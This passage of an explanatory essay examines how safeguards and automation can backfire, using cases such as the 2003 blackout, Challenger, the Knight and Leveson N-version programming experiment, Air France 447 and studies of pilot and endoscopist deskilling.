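AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to add a safeguard against an existing one by limiting how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks fail. Ordinary testing might well have missed the original defect, which depended on rare timing. In a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the database team included among the lessons formal modelling, in which engineers describe a system mathematically and check what happens when its steps occur in different orders.

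### The safeguard spreads the trouble

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. This protects the line but shifts its load to the remaining lines. If another relay incorrectly registers the heavier load as a fault, it disconnects a healthy line, and more lines can then be disconnected in the same way.

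In the 1990s the engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp studied what they called hidden failures in relays. These are defects that make a relay disconnect the wrong equipment when something else on the grid goes wrong. They are dangerous because they appear when the grid has already lost a line and has less spare capacity. Phadke and Thorp cited a study of major disturbances in North America from 1984 to 1988, which found that relays had played some part in about three quarters of them.

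Relays operate whenever lines fail, so one would expect to find them in most large disturbances. The study also left out the faults that relays isolated before they became major. The three-quarters share therefore does not show that relays caused that many of the disturbances, or that the grid would be safer without them. It does suggest that large blackouts seldom result from the original fault alone, and that engineers should look closely at how protective equipment responds to that fault.

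A US-Canadian task force found that the blackout of 14 August 2003, for example, began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees within about 40 minutes. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working earlier that afternoon, so its operators did not realise how weak their grid had become. Electricity shifted to smaller lines, which failed one after another.

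At 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line, called Sammis–Star, although nothing was touching it. The relay was a backup, meant to act if other relays failed to clear a fault further away. It estimated the distance to a fault by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers voltage and raises current. An overloaded grid can have a similar effect. If voltage drops by 10% and current rises by 30%, the result falls by about 31%, as if a fault had appeared on the line. Within about eight minutes after the line was disconnected, the cascade had cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

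The relay worked as set, but its settings did not allow for such a heavy load. Engineers usually prefer a relay that disconnects too readily, because a missed fault can destroy equipment and a healthy grid can manage without one line. But when a grid has already lost several lines, a needless disconnection can be disastrous. Phadke and Thorp suggested that when the grid is under stress, two out of three relays should have to signal a fault before a line is disconnected. This would guard against a single faulty relay, but not against three with the same bad setting. After 2003, regulators took a simpler approach, requiring utilities to set relays on important lines to tolerate much heavier loads.

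### The safeguard invites more risk

A safeguard can work perfectly and still fail to make people safer if having it changes how they behave. In a 2004 article, Sagan described three ways redundancy, the use of backups, can backfire. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

First, an added safeguard can introduce a danger that defeats the other safeguards. An extra guard may help stop thieves, but could also help them from inside. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a team of ten has almost a 1 in 100 chance of including one. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984.

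Second, people may shirk responsibility when they know that somebody else is on watch. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors who miss faults independently of each other would together miss only 1%. If each relaxed and missed 20%, the pair would miss 4%, which is still better than one careful inspector alone. They would do worse only if each missed more than about 32%. Shirking therefore has to be severe to cancel out the whole benefit of a second inspector, but much less can make safety calculations far too optimistic.

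Third, an organisation may use its extra protection to operate faster or in more dangerous conditions, which Sagan called overcompensation. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, shows how this can happen. Two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the rings might not seal properly in the cold and advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The company's managers overruled them, and one of their written reasons was that the backup ring would seal if the primary did not.

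In 1982, NASA stopped classifying the second ring as a reliable backup because the joint could bend under pressure and leave a gap. Cold also stiffened both rings, so it could make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster, and all seven astronauts died.

It is hard to say how much the backup contributed to the decision. The managers also argued that the evidence about cold was inconclusive, NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, and the shuttle programme was used to accepting known problems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the programme had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights to continue before engineers had fully resolved a potential problem. Measuring overcompensation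 would require knowing what the managers would have decided if the joint had had only one ring.

Confidence in backups can also lead people to dismiss warnings. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted after the plane descended out of the ash, and it landed safely at Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault.

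Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk taking, but object that he treats redundancy as the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, make parts depend less on each other, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. These measures don't need a backup component, although people may still take more risks if they feel safer.

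In most of these cases, a fairly modest test or question could have exposed the danger beforehand:

| How the safeguard did harm | Case | Trigger | What could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke | Fermi 1, 1966 | Thin plates came loose in the coolant | Asking at the design stage what a loose plate could block; investigating the high temperatures that summer |
| It broke | CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file used the 21st item for the first time | Testing a specific value for every item; releasing the file to a few machines first |
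| It acted on false information | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One sensor gave a false angle | Comparing the two sensors; testing a false reading with ordinary crews in a simulator |
| It clashed with another mechanism | AWS, 2025 | One Enactor ran unusually late | Modelling the different orders in which the Enactors could act |
| It spread the trouble | Blackout of 2003 | A healthy line carried a heavy load at low voltage | Checking relay settings against the loads expected after other lines fail |
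| It invited more risk | *Challenger*, 1986 | Managers approved a launch in the cold, partly because of the backup ring | Testing whether the second ring sealed in the cold after the first had failed |

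## Do added safeguards make systems safer on balance?

Investigators report on accidents that a safeguard caused, but nobody investigates an accident that a relay or a warning light prevented. Cases like Fermi 1 and the 737 MAX are therefore not enough to determine whether safeguards do more good than harm. That depends on how often safeguards prevent accidents and how often they cause them, and a short calculation shows which rates matter.

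### The break-even rule

Suppose that dangerous events arrive at a rate of *L* per year, and that each becomes an accident unless a safeguard stops it. The safeguard misses a fraction *q* of these events and causes accidents of its own at a rate of *m* per year. Without the safeguard there are *L* accidents a year, and with it there are *Lq* + *m*. The safeguard helps only when

*m* < *L*(1 − *q*)

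If there are ten dangerous events a year and a safeguard misses 1% of them, it prevents 9.9 accidents a year. It could cause nine a year and still be worth having. A safeguard against something rare must cause far fewer accidents to be worth having. If a reactor would melt down once in 10,000 years, a device that contains meltdowns must cause accidents less often than that. The plates at Fermi 1 caused an accident seven years after engineers added them to the design.

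The rule assumes that all accidents are equally bad and that people behave as before. If the accidents a safeguard causes are typically five times as bad as those it prevents, *m* has to be a fifth as large. If people respond to a safeguard that stops half of all dangerous events by taking twice as many risks, it does no good, even if it never causes an accident itself. One that stops 99% would still help unless they took 100 times as many. Overcompensation is therefore a bigger worry with mediocre safeguards than with excellent ones.

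Downer applies similar reasoning to an imaginary aircraft with unreliable engines. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The plane can fly on one engine but crashes if they all fail. With two engines the risk of a crash is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the extra protection against losing every engine. Boeing reached the same conclusion about its two-engine 777, using very different probabilities.

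### Failures that layers share

Most hazardous systems have more than one safeguard, and engineers often estimate their combined reliability by multiplying the probabilities that each will fail. If each of two backups fails once in 10,000 times, both should fail together only once in 100 million. Downer points out that regulators depend heavily on this calculation. The American aviation regulator wants a safety-critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a system for that long, so manufacturers test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities.

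Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts is valid only if the failures are independent. In July 1989, fragments from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10, a failure the industry had considered impossible. In June 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle, and its identical backup failed the same way within milliseconds. People can also cause several parts to fail together. Several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 after the same staff serviced all three and left the same oil seals off each one.

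A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each layer misses a fraction *q* of dangerous events, and that a fraction *b* of those misses have causes that disable every layer at once. The chance that all *n* layers miss an event is then about

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on the number of layers. The table below assumes that each layer misses 1% of events, 10% of those misses have shared causes, and ten dangerous events occur each year.

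| Layers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with shared causes | Average gap between missed events, with shared causes | The last layer helps only if it causes an accident less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 years | 9.9 times a year |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 93 years | once in 11 years |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 100 years | once in 1,250 years |
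| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 | 100 years | once in 138,000 years |

If the layers failed independently, a third would lengthen the gap between accidents from 1,000 years to 100,000. With shared causes, it lengthens the gap only from 93 years to 100, and that gain disappears if the new layer itself causes an accident more than about once in 1,250 years. Keeping two layers and halving the shared fraction of failures to 5% would lengthen the gap to about 169 years. On these figures, engineers with two decent safeguards should spend their money on reducing the safeguards' shared causes of failure rather than on adding a third.

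The 10% is only an illustration, and engineers rarely know the true figure. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that safety-critical software needs. The harm a layer does is just as hard to measure. Nobody can watch a third safeguard for 1,250 years, so its supporters and critics both have to rely mostly on argument.

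### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running two copies gives little protection against a programming error. In N-version programming, separate people or teams write different programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. This would make software extremely reliable if the programs failed independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

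Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and checked the answers against a program that had already been through several million tests.

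Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. The specification was clear, and students at both universities had faults that produced shared failures, so copying is unlikely to explain them. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common misconceptions, because the people who write the tests share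 them.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

The experiment's critics were Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed the method, and several of his former students. They objected that the experiment had used classroom programmers, a small problem and a "casual programming process", and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. None of the UCLA experiments had tested statistically for independence. Counting identical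 faults, as the critics had done, was not enough to show independence, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input.

The best evidence in the dispute came from a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs using methods close to those the critics recommended. The team, which included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent, although voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

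Knight and Leveson were right that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently, but they never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Their programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long and all did the same job, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere. Few researchers had checked whether the same money would prevent more failures if spent on testing. Cost now matters less because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions again, though programs written by AI models may share mistakes too.

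Engineers can also compare two programs and stop the system if they disagree, without determining which is right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This method works where stopping is safe, but it doesn't protect against both programs making the same mistake.

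### Airline accident rates

Accident rates include the accidents that safeguards cause as well as those they fail to prevent. Airliners have gained many safeguards since the 1960s, including ground-proximity warnings and collision-avoidance systems. If these did more harm than good, flying should have become more dangerous, unless other improvements offset the harm.

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's chance of being killed fell by a factor of about 39, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% between 2006–15 and 2016–25. Progress may have slowed recently. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 1.32 accidents of all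 kinds per million flights in 2025, slightly above the 2021–25 average of 1.27.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations by their technology:

| Generation | Technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 2008 |
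| 3 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | Electronic flight controls that keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

These figures are weaker evidence for automation than they appear, partly because they don't all cover the same period, as the last column shows. The generation 1 figure covers flying before 1982, when training, regulation and air traffic control were also different. Generations 3 and 4 cover the same ten years, but different airlines fly them in different places. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines that had passed an IATA safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*.

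The planes' age and cargo use also affect the comparison. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 planes, and two of those were cargo planes more than 30 years old. Airbus left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established its cause. That plane was generation 4, although one more accident would raise a ten-year average only slightly. Airbus also puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two crashes involving MCAS count against the less automated group. Airbus has an interest in the comparison because its own planes made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

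Boeing's figures for individual models suggest that the flight controls explain less than the table implies. The 737 models introduced in the late 1990s belong to generation 3, and the original Airbus A320 family belongs to generation 4. Over their service lives, the two have had almost the same rate of fatal crashes that destroyed the plane, 0.08 and 0.07 per million departures. The A320 started about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so its design may still have given it some advantage. But the previous 737 models, also in generation 3, had a rate of 0.27, so most of the improvement from that rate must have come from something other than the technology that separates generations 3 and 4.

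Comparing how much different kinds of accident declined provides better evidence for particular safeguards. Airbus' *Accident Rates* shows that generation 4 planes had 91% fewer fatal accidents per flight from loss of control than generation 3 planes. Generation 4 flight controls are designed to prevent these accidents. Fatal accidents in which planes ran off the runway fell by only 60%. If better airlines, newer planes and safer airports reduced both kinds by 60%, the flight controls would have prevented about three quarters of the remaining loss-of-control accidents. This estimate is rough, because fatal accidents are few and better training may have helped more with one kind than the other. But general progress alone would not obviously produce such a large difference.

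NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) compared light aircraft that had electronic displays with similar ones that had dials, and found that the displays had not brought the expected improvement in safety. Max Trescott's blog post on the study, *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, gives 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for planes with the displays and 0.43 for those without. Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* describes a later study of 20,000 light aircraft, which found more accidents with the displays during take-offs and landings.

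Pilots with the new displays may have made longer or more difficult flights, so these figures do not prove that the displays caused crashes. But airlines introduced electronic displays alongside intensive training and close supervision, which many private pilots lack. The airline record is strong evidence that equipment, training and investigation together can greatly improve safety, but much weaker evidence that equipment alone would. Airlines also took equipment away, as when many long-distance planes went from four engines to two.

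### The dispute over Perrow's theory

Perrow could accept most of this, because he always held that system accidents are rare. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers were more interested in why some organisations have so few accidents of any kind. Their examples of these "high-reliability organisations" included American air traffic control, electricity grid management and two aircraft carriers. They credited technical expertise, a habit of learning from small failures, and a willingness to let people on the spot make decisions. They also valued redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

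Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 programs, criticised both sides with Dulac and other colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that Perrow's grid is a poor guide to risk. It implies high accident rates for aircraft and nuclear weapons, but airlines are very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he placed among the less troublesome industries, have killed many people. Perrow also classified whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems to be complex partly because they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

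However, a record without accidents is limited evidence of safety. Leveson and colleagues cite more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. If such accidents happened on average once in 50 years, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in 60 years. The record is strong evidence against frequent accidents, but it cannot rule out a rate of once in 50 years, which would be far too high for a catastrophe of this size. Sagan's history of near misses with nuclear weapons does not settle the question either, because readers can credit either good defences or good luck for the lack of a detonation.

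Dulac and colleagues object that the high-reliability researchers mostly studied systems with plenty of slack. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes well apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. A junior sailor can safely call off a landing because there is seldom other traffic nearby, whereas a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may come close to a plane taking off from another runway. Dulac and colleagues add that these examples support Perrow if anything, since he expected loosely coupled systems to be safer.

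The researchers also chose organisations with good records and then looked for habits they shared. This method cannot show that those habits caused the good records, because organisations with many accidents may have the same habits.

Leveson and colleagues think that both sides misunderstood redundancy. Backups protect well against parts wearing out or breaking at random, but not against design mistakes. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and turned off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so a second copy of either would not have prevented the crash.

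Perrow claimed that efforts to make such systems safer must add complexity, but he neglected alternatives to redundancy that need not do so, such as replacing a hazardous material. That these alternatives exist does not show how often engineers can use them. Leveson and colleagues call redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive approaches, but they support this with examples and an earlier book by Leveson, without comparing accident rates. They also acknowledge that simpler, looser designs are often less efficient. For instance, keeping planes further apart limits how many can fly. A company may therefore choose a more productive system even when it knows how to build a safer one.

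A proper test of Perrow's theory would measure complexity and coupling in individual designs, without looking at their accidents, and then compare accident rates for similar hazards. Perrow acknowledged that the theory needed testing on new systems with stricter definitions. Until somebody does this, complexity and coupling are more useful as properties for designers to reduce than as predictors of which industries will have disasters.

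### Robust yet fragile systems

Accident rates can also fall while the danger of a rare, large accident grows. In work that began in 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described systems that are "robust yet fragile". Designers protect these systems well against the shocks they expect, which leaves them open to rare or unexpected ones. One of their models is a forest in which sparks land more often in some places than others. To save the most timber, a planner puts firebreaks close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. Most fires stay small, but a spark in an unusual place burns a huge area.

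Minimizing average damage can make rare disasters worse. In a simple example, a town has 11 units of money to spend on preventing two kinds of flood, one that comes every year and one that comes every 100 years. The damage from each flood is 1 divided by the amount spent on preventing it. If the town splits the money equally, the damage averages about 0.18 a year. Spending 10 units on the yearly flood and 1 on the rare flood minimizes the average, cutting it by 40%, but the rare flood then does 5.5 times as much damage as it would under the equal split.

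The town's choice is sensible if its estimate of the odds is right. If the rare flood comes every ten years, the two plans are equally good, and if it comes more often, the equal split is better. The town has little evidence about rare floods, since a century of records would contain only one or two. The plan that looks better will also produce better results for many years, whether or not the estimate is right.

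This is a more precise version of Cook's warning that technology replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones, but it does not imply that every safeguard makes large failures worse. A town with more money could reduce the damage from both floods and also move houses away from the river. The trade-off arises because the budget is fixed and the planner is trying to reduce average damage. A planner who cared more about the worst case would spend the money differently.

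### Bode's integral

In one kind of system, engineers can prove that reducing one weakness must increase another. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as a thermostat does. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out a limit on such controllers in the 1940s. Let *S* be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If *S* is 0.5, the controller halves the effect, and if it is 2, the controller doubles it. *S* depends on the frequency of the disturbance, *ω*, which measures how quickly it goes back and forth. For a stable system of a common type,

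∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Because the total must be zero, reducing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place makes another rise. Noise-cancelling headphones that rely on feedback can reduce the low rumble of an aircraft engine but make some higher sounds slightly louder. The correction takes time to arrive, so it can add to a quickly changing sound instead of cancelling it. For a system that would be unstable without its controller, such as some fighter aircraft, the total is greater than zero, so amplification must outweigh reduction.

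The controller can still be well worth having. Engineers can often put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare or harmless, or spread it thinly across many frequencies. Halving disturbances across one unit of frequency could require amplifying them by only 0.7% across 100 units, although real equipment cannot respond over an unlimited range. The equation also applies only to a single linear feedback loop, in which a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and only if the loop's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Because the equation describes how strongly a system reacts to disturbances, not how many accidents it has, it gives no reason to think that a hospital's second generator must create as much danger as it removes.

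## What happens to the people who run automated systems?

Accident rates measure how well a machine and its operators perform together, so they don't show how the operators would manage if the machine stopped. Over years of working with automation, people can change in three ways that are easy to confuse. They may lose a skill, which researchers can test for by taking the tool away and seeing whether performance drops. They may lose their understanding of the system, which researchers can test for by asking them to explain what it is doing or predict what it will do next. Or they may trust the system too much, which researchers can test for by making it give a wrong answer and seeing whether people follow it.

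### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to do without them. These designers automate every task they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation for faults and handle rare emergencies. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either job.

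Taking over in an emergency requires skills and knowledge that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

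Watching for faults is difficult because so little happens. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. And if a company installed a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly judge those decisions.

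She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned while working by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Bainbridge supported this reasoning with other people's studies, a few of which favoured automation. In one, pilots did a single control task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot when managing a whole simulated cockpit. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies if the autopilot was on. Her argument gives reason to expect trouble when automation suddenly hands over control, but is much less useful for estimating how often that will happen.

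### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only one landing and two take-offs. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident agency BEA, reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders. The times are in Universal Time.

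- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The co-pilot took over, and as the plane rolled to the right he steered left and pulled the nose up sharply. A stall warning sounded briefly.
- **2:10:16.** The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The plane was climbing, at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and he asked his colleague several times to descend.
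- **2:10:51.** The stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds later all three speed displays agreed again, so the original fault was over. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.
- **2:11:42.** The captain returned. The plane was at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning stopped, although the plane was still stalled.
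- **2:12:17.** The co-pilot lowered the nose, and the warning started again.
- **2:14:28.** The plane hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

The warning stopped because the designers had programmed the computers to reject readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the co-pilot apparently responded by pulling the nose back up, and nobody in the cockpit ever mentioned a stall.

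The co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed, though the crash is often cited as a case of lost skill. Neither had trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to handle false speed readings. Their stall exercises had taken place at around 10,000 feet, and they knew in advance that the plane would stall. This fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators better than her worry about experienced operators losing their skills.

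The crew also lacked information. The computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. Too much trust in the automation may have contributed too. An A330 normally prevents its pilots from stalling it, but that protection had switched off along with the autopilot. BEA thought the co-pilot might have believed that the plane could not stall. He may also have been following guidance bars on his display, which kept disappearing and coming back and at times pointed upwards.

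Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude before, and they had not followed the official procedure either. Their planes stayed near their intended paths and came to no harm. Airbus, Air France and the regulators counted the procedure as a protection, so they concentrated on improving the sensors and did not ask why crews kept skipping the procedure. Air France had fitted new sensors to the first of its planes two days before the crash. The safety plan relied on pilots to steady the plane and then diagnose the fault, but a single surprise left this crew unable to do either, which was in effect a common-cause failure of two human safeguards.

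### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off, yet most of the 16 still flew well by hand.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Three went below the minimum safe altitude. Seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the landing by at least two nautical miles.

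The researchers also blocked the speed sensors, much as ice had on Flight 447, and turned off the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as they should have. Even so, half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test or group of pilots who flew without automation to compare these results with, so the pilots may always have had some of these weaknesses. The navigation results are the best evidence that skills were lost, because all 16 pilots had practised the older radio method thoroughly in training and none had kept practising it. The results also match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their manual skills but forgot procedures.

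Pilots who reported more daydreaming during the session made more navigation errors. The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill to do its work themselves. But people who are easily distracted would make more errors anyway, and 16 pilots are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Polish and Norwegian endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The 19 doctors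 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

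Something other than AI may have changed over those months, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion*, which found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible factors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone. The medical harm is uncertain too, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

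A larger study has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
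|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. This is decent evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced group, because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

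Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, and cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A habit of scanning the screen less would be easier to reverse than lost knowledge. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which the Polish doctors might have been missing. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a recent study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years. The Polish result is a reason for concern, but no one has replicated it yet.

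### Learning a skill with AI

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors and pilots risk losing. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done.

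The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Within the AI group, those who handed the assistant the whole job tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also came right after a single session, so it didn't measure what either group would know after a year on the job.

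In a larger trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely prevented the drop on the exam.

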